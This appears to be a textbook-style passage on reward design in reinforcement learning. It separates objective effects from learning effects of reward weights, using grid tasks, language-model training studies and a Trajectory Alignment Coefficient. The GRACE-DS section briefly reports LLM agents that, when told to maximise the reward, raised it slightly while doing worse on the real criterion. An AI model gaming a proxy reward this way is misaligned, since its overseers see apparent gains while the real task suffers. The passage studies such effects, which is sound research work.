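We can list the best routes on the submarine map, but in most real tasks nobody knows the optimal policy. The usual substitute is the best policy found so far for those weights, from any algorithm, run or earlier project, including runs that trained on different weights. Its training reward can't exceed the optimum, so a learned policy that scores 3 points below it has a learning gap of at least 3 points on that reward.

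An upper limit on the best score is harder to get, but it can sometimes be calculated because the best score is a convex function of the weights. On the convex map, the best scores at treasure weights of 0.1 and 0.3 imply that the best score at 0.2 is at most 13.25, so a policy that scores 12 there is within 1.25 points of the optimum. A designer could also solve a smaller version of the task exactly and check whether the algorithm finds the optimum.

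A stand-in for the optimal policy can be nearly optimal on the training reward and still have a very different score on the criterion. On the original map at a treasure weight of 0.13, the nineteen-step route scores −0.41 and the one-step route −0.74, a difference of 0.33. On the criterion (0.7, 0.3), they score 23.9 and −0.4. Someone who mistook the one-step route for the optimum would therefore underestimate V by 24.3 points. Near a breakpoint, it is better to report the objective effect as a range than as a single number.

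### Changes that help only by making learning easier

Correct potential-based shaping has no objective effect because V₂ = V₁, so any real change in the score on the task reward comes from learning, as in Müller and Kudenko's Cart Pole experiments.

Something similar is true of reweighting when the old training weights were also the criterion. No policy scores higher on the criterion than the optimal policy for it, so V₁ is the maximum and the objective effect of any other weights is zero or negative. If the new agent scores higher, it must have learned better or been lucky. In the earlier comparison of three submarine agents, the agent trained at (0.75, 0.25) scored 0.5 more on the criterion than the one trained on the criterion. Both sets of weights have the same optimal policy, so the gain was entirely a learning effect.

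In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this possibility into a design problem, now called the optimal reward problem. The designer fixes a criterion and a learning agent, then looks for the training reward that gives the agent the highest expected score on that criterion. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis attributed the benefit to the agent's limitations. An agent that could plan and learn perfectly would do best with the designer's own criterion as its reward, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward.

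Hungry-Thirsty, one of the 2009 paper's test tasks, illustrates the role of weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified version. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The criterion counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry, but the training reward is a weighted combination of hunger and thirst.

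Suppose an agent receives reward a on each step without hunger and reward b on each step without thirst. Under one policy, the agent goes back and forth between food and water, and is free of hunger 40% of the time and free of thirst 70% of the time. Under another, it stays at the water and never eats, and is free of thirst 90% of the time. The average rewards are 0.4a + 0.7b and 0.9b, so the first policy is better as long as b is less than 2a.

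With b = 0, the agent gets no reward for drinking until it has discovered that drinking lets it eat. A moderate b rewards drinking immediately, which may speed up learning, and keeps the better policy optimal. Above 2a, the thirst weight has a harmful objective effect, and even a perfect learner would stay at the water and go hungry. The designer therefore wants a weight that is large enough to help the learner but below the breakpoint.

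### Scoring every policy under every set of weights

Once the designer has measured each policy's value vector, scoring every policy under every set of weights is a useful check that takes almost no extra work. The next table shows these scores for three agents trained on the convex map at different treasure weights. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Treasure weight in training | Route learned | Score at 0.1 | Score at 0.25 | Score at 0.5 |
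|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 steps, treasure 78 | **1.5** | 14.25 | 35.5 |
| 0.25 | 13 steps, treasure 112 | −0.5 | 18.25 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 14 steps, treasure 116 | −1.0 | **18.5** | **51.0** |

The useful comparisons are within columns, where every policy is scored with the same treasure weight. At a weight of 0.25, the agent trained at 0.5 scores 0.25 points more than the agent trained at 0.25, so the agent trained at 0.25 fell at least 0.25 points short of the best policy for its own training reward. A higher score within a row is a false improvement, because the policy is the same in every cell.

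The check can reveal a learning gap but can't rule one out. The agent trained at 0.5 has the highest score in its own column, but none of the three agents found the optimal policy, which scores 52.5 there. Adding policies from other runs makes the check stricter. Measurement error can also produce a small lead, so the value vectors must be accurate enough for the comparison.

If an agent fails the check, the designer can train it again under the same weights, starting from the policy that outperformed it. If the agent keeps or improves on that policy, insufficient exploration probably held it back in the first run. If it drifts back to its old behaviour, its algorithm may be unstable or may maximise something other than the stated reward.

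This last problem is common in language-model training. As the GDPO calculations showed, normalising each reward separately changes the effective weights, so a policy can score worse on the nominal weighted sum and still be better on the objective being optimised. The designer should repeat the scoring with the effective weights before attributing the result to incomplete learning. If training includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, the score must include that penalty too.

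A second check is to look at one component at a time. If a component gets worse after the designer raises only its weight, the earlier inequality rules out the change in the objective as the cause, which leaves imperfect learning or noise. The same reasoning applies to the reverse pattern in GDPO's length experiment. This check requires the weights before rescaling, because raising one weight and then rescaling them all to sum to 1 makes it look as if every weight changed.

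### Changing the algorithm

The objective effect, V₂ − V₁, depends on the rewards and the environment but not on the learning algorithm. If two algorithms train on the same two sets of weights, any difference between their changes in score therefore comes from learning or chance. In the earlier example, one algorithm gained 7.4 points on the criterion when the weights changed. An algorithm that learned perfectly at both settings would gain 6.5, so the remaining 0.9 is the first algorithm's learning effect. If one algorithm improves and another gets worse, the objective effect can't explain both results.

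This comparison requires algorithms that maximise the same objective, which rules out comparing GRPO with GDPO as if they differed only in learning ability. It also requires trying each set of weights with each algorithm, because a designer who changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) reports computational experiments in which a reward that worked well with one learning algorithm and its settings was not the best for others. A reward can therefore be overfitted to an algorithm. Booth and co-authors also watched expert practitioners design rewards and found signs of the same overfitting. In the terms used here, the experts had partly tuned their rewards for a learning effect, which may not carry over to a different learner.

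The experts also tended to judge a reward by whether it ranked individual situations sensibly, although an agent maximises the total over time. In Hungry-Thirsty, weights of 0.3 on avoiding hunger and 0.7 on avoiding thirst give 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.7 for hunger alone, 0.3 for thirst alone and 0 for both. This ranking is sensible, with neither at the top and both at the bottom. But with the percentages assumed above, staying at the water earns 0.63 per step and going back and forth earns 0.61, so the better of the two policies is never to eat.

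### Repeating the runs

The same algorithm can also learn different policies from the same reward, because the initial settings, the order of the data and the agent's choices are partly random. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured this variation for Qwen3-8B, a language model they trained to reason about whether to speak at a given moment in a group conversation. One reward gave 1 point for a correct decision. The other gave 1.3 points if the decision was correct and cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed it.

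They trained the model with GRPO three times on each reward. To measure how much the model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning, they replaced all of the reasoning with meaningless filler and, in a separate test, kept only the first half. The table shows how much more often the filler changed the decision. The averages are calculated from the individual runs.

| Run | Reward for correctness only | Reward with the bonus |
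|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| Average | 0.029 | 0.084 |

Someone who trained only one pair could have found that the bonus raised dependence by 0.18 (the second pair) or lowered it by 0.047 (the third). The averages differ by 0.056, about the same as the standard error of that difference, so three runs per reward are too few to tell whether the bonus had any effect.

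Each run's result was statistically significant on its own test examples. Testing on more examples measures one trained model more precisely but doesn't show how much another training run would differ. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that comparisons between rewards should treat the training run, not the test example, as the unit of evidence.

They are equally cautious about decision quality, which they measure by macro-F1, a score that gives equal importance to speaking and staying silent. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training on correctness and 0.549 after training with one version of the bonus. They treat these results as indistinguishable. But the published run-by-run figures are for dependence on reasoning, so they don't directly show how much macro-F1 varies.

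The study also tested whether the model had received too little training signal. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and about 15 of every 16 groups were like this. More varied sampling, larger groups and longer training cut the share to about 3 in 16, but macro-F1 stayed in the same range. This makes a shortage of training signal a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the model had reached the optimum. If the model is confidently wrong about a situation, every answer in the group may still be wrong, leaving GRPO no signal to correct the error.

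### A penalty that seemed to work too well

In another run, Mendi and Bent kept the reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for speaking at the wrong time, but subtracted 0.5 each time the model stayed silent when it should have spoken. The model then missed 15.8% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% before training and 39.5% after training on correctness alone. It also spoke at 79.0% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% and 32.9% respectively, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.261.

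The penalty was meant to reduce missed moments, but the new reward does not justify speaking this often. If speaking is right with probability p, speaking earns p on average and staying silent earns (1 − p) − 0.5p, so speaking is better when p is above 0.4, compared with 0.5 under the original reward. About 13% of moments in the benchmark call for speaking. At that rate, the retrained model speaks about 80% of the time and is right in only about 14% of those cases.

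Scoring the published error rates under the new reward makes the learning gap visible:

| Policy | Average under the new reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the new reward | 0.28 |
| Trained on correctness only | 0.64 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.69 |
| Always silent | 0.81 |

The model trained on the new reward scores lowest on it, so its change in behaviour can't be explained by the penalty changing which behaviour is optimal on this mix of moments. The training data may have contained a much larger share of moments that called for speaking. But the model trained on correctness would still score higher on the new reward unless those moments made up more than about 56% of the data.

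Normalisation may also have cancelled the extra penalty. Each prompt allows only one kind of mistake, so its answers can earn only two rewards. Standard GRPO turns any two values into the same advantages, whether they are 1 and 0 or 1 and −0.5. If the software divided by the standard deviation, the penalty had no effect, and the change must have come from the data or from chance. Mendi and Bent present the result only as a single run at one untuned setting. It shows that a model can miss fewer moments while still writing out its reasoning, but it is weak evidence about what the penalty does.

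### Three weightings for a medical model

Published comparisons of reward weights often give only a final score. In *CAREAgent*, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write clinical orders, such as prescriptions and tests, from patient records. After supervised training, they used GRPO with three rewards, for format, reasoning and the final answer, each of which was +1 or −1. They chose weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and compared these with equal weights and with weights that favoured reasoning.

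The criterion was F1, which combines the share of the model's orders that match the doctors' with the share of the doctors' orders that the model produced. The table includes the model before reinforcement learning.

| Weights (format : reasoning : answer) | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
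| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

The chosen weights did best on all three datasets. On two of them, the model performed worse after training with either alternative than it had before training. Hou and colleagues suggest that a high weight on reasoning encourages explanations that look coherent but lead to worse answers.

That would be an objective effect, and the weights make it possible. Under the chosen weights, a correctly formatted response with sound reasoning but a wrong answer earns −0.2, while one with flawed reasoning but a right answer earns 0.4. Under 1 : 6 : 3, scaled to add up to 1, the first earns 0.4 and the second −0.2. With equal weights they tie. A model that often has to sacrifice sound reasoning for a right answer, or the reverse, will therefore have a different optimal policy under each set of weights.

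But sound reasoning and right answers need not conflict, and a model that always produced both in the correct format would earn the maximum reward of 1 under all three weightings. If training could reach such a policy, changing the weights would not change the optimal policy, and the differences in F1 would come from the learning process and chance. It is unknown how close a model of this size can get.

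Each trained model's average score on each reward component would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison includes only precision, recall and F1. With those averages, anyone could score all three models under all three weightings. A sharper test is to compare the models trained with weights 1 : 6 : 3 and 1 : 3 : 6. The second weighting moves 3 units of weight from reasoning to the answer, so if both policies are optimal, the average answer reward minus the average reasoning reward can't be lower for the second model. If it is lower, learning or noise must be part of the explanation.

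F1 can also change for reasons the training reward doesn't capture, because the answer reward only separates right from wrong, whereas F1 gives partial credit for a list of orders. The published figures are averages over three runs and don't include the spread between them, so smaller differences, such as the 0.82 points between 1 : 3 : 6 and 1 : 6 : 3 on the hospital data, are hard to judge. The lead of at least 4 points on ClinicalBench is stronger evidence that the weights made a difference, but it doesn't show why.

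### Changing the weights while behaviour stays fixed

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, separated two questions that a single retraining experiment combines. Their test environment gives language-model agents data-science tasks and scores them on a weighted sum of predictive performance (0.55), planning (0.15), and code and process quality (0.30). They chose these weights before comparing agents. The final criterion, which is separate from this reward, measures predictions on hidden test data, on a scale where a simple baseline scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. A missing result counts as 0.

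One experiment reran agents under 15 sets of weights, with 120 attempts for each. The average criterion score was 0.521 under the default weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 under the others. None of the 14 differences from the default was statistically significant. For one of the four ways of organising the agent's work, two alternatives scored slightly higher than the default, with confidence intervals that barely excluded zero, but this is weak evidence given so many comparisons.

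This does not show that reward weights hardly matter in training, because the agents were prompted and the reward never updated their parameters. The confidence intervals for the overall averages also extended about 0.05 in each direction, so differences of up to a tenth of the default score remain possible.

In a separate analysis, Tsymbalov and colleagues recalculated the rewards of 3,360 completed attempts under the same 15 weightings. The behaviour and criterion scores were already fixed, so any difference in reward came from the measurement alone, as in the submarine's false improvement. They then checked how well each weighting ranked the attempts at a task. The average rank correlation between the reward and the criterion was 0.176 with the default weights, 0.239 with all the weight on performance and 0.050 with all the weight on code, so even the best weighting was only a rough guide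 to the final result.

The researchers also told some agents to maximise the reward. These agents earned slightly more reward than agents given the ordinary instructions (by 0.003 or 0.014, depending on how much they knew about the scoring), but their criterion scores were lower by 0.050 and 0.039. The instruction would have looked like an improvement to anyone who measured only the reward.

### Checking the reward before training

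Some mistakes in the weights can be found without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and co-authors propose eight simple checks for rewards. They applied these checks to published work on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all the rewards they examined. Muslimani and colleagues cite this work for the finding that reward shaping is common in the field, where careless shaping could be dangerous.

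One way to check a reward is to compare how it ranks a few possible outcomes with how a person would rank them. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive is worth 10, leaving the car parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes 10% of the time is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Driving is better than parking for any crash rate below one in six. Raising the crash penalty to 500 would lower that threshold to about 2%. Someone who saw an agent crash after training on the original reward might blame the algorithm, although the weights made risky driving optimal.

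Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns such comparisons into a number. A person ranks pairs of runs, or pairs of policies that produce different runs with known probabilities, and the designer checks whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The full formula also adjusts for ties. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. The driving example has four items and so six pairs. A cautious person would rank the parked car above the risky driver but agree with the reward on the other five pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

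In tasks that never end, potential-based shaping cannot change the coefficient if both items in each pair have the same distribution of start states. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change it either. Changing the weights usually does, so the coefficient can help determine whether the new reward is closer to what the person wants.

The coefficient measures agreement over the whole ranking, but the optimal policy depends only on which policy ranks first. For the ten submarine routes, the rankings at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.3) differ in one pair, so their coefficient is 0.96, and the optimal route is the same. If the reversed pair had been the top two routes, the coefficient would still have been 0.96, but the optimal route would have changed. Between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), 29 of the 45 pairs are reversed and the coefficient is −0.29.

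The coefficient compares rewards, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can learn from them. To test whether it helps people choose, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose repeatedly between two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. All of them could see 12 example runs ranked by an "expert". They chose with the two rewards alone, with the coefficients added, and with both the coefficients and a chart of the rankings.

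The researchers counted a choice as successful if the chosen reward led to better learned policies on the criterion. To avoid relying on one learner, they trained three algorithms on each reward with 18 combinations of settings and 10 random seeds, or 540 runs, and averaged the results. Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it and 95% with the chart as well. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without the coefficient to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with both.

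The task was easier in the study than it would be in practice. The expert's ranking and the evaluation of the learned policies were both based on the number of steps without hunger. The coefficient therefore showed participants how closely each reward agreed with the criterion used to judge their choice. A real expert might rank runs inconsistently or care about something the criterion leaves out, and the wrong weights could then have a high coefficient.
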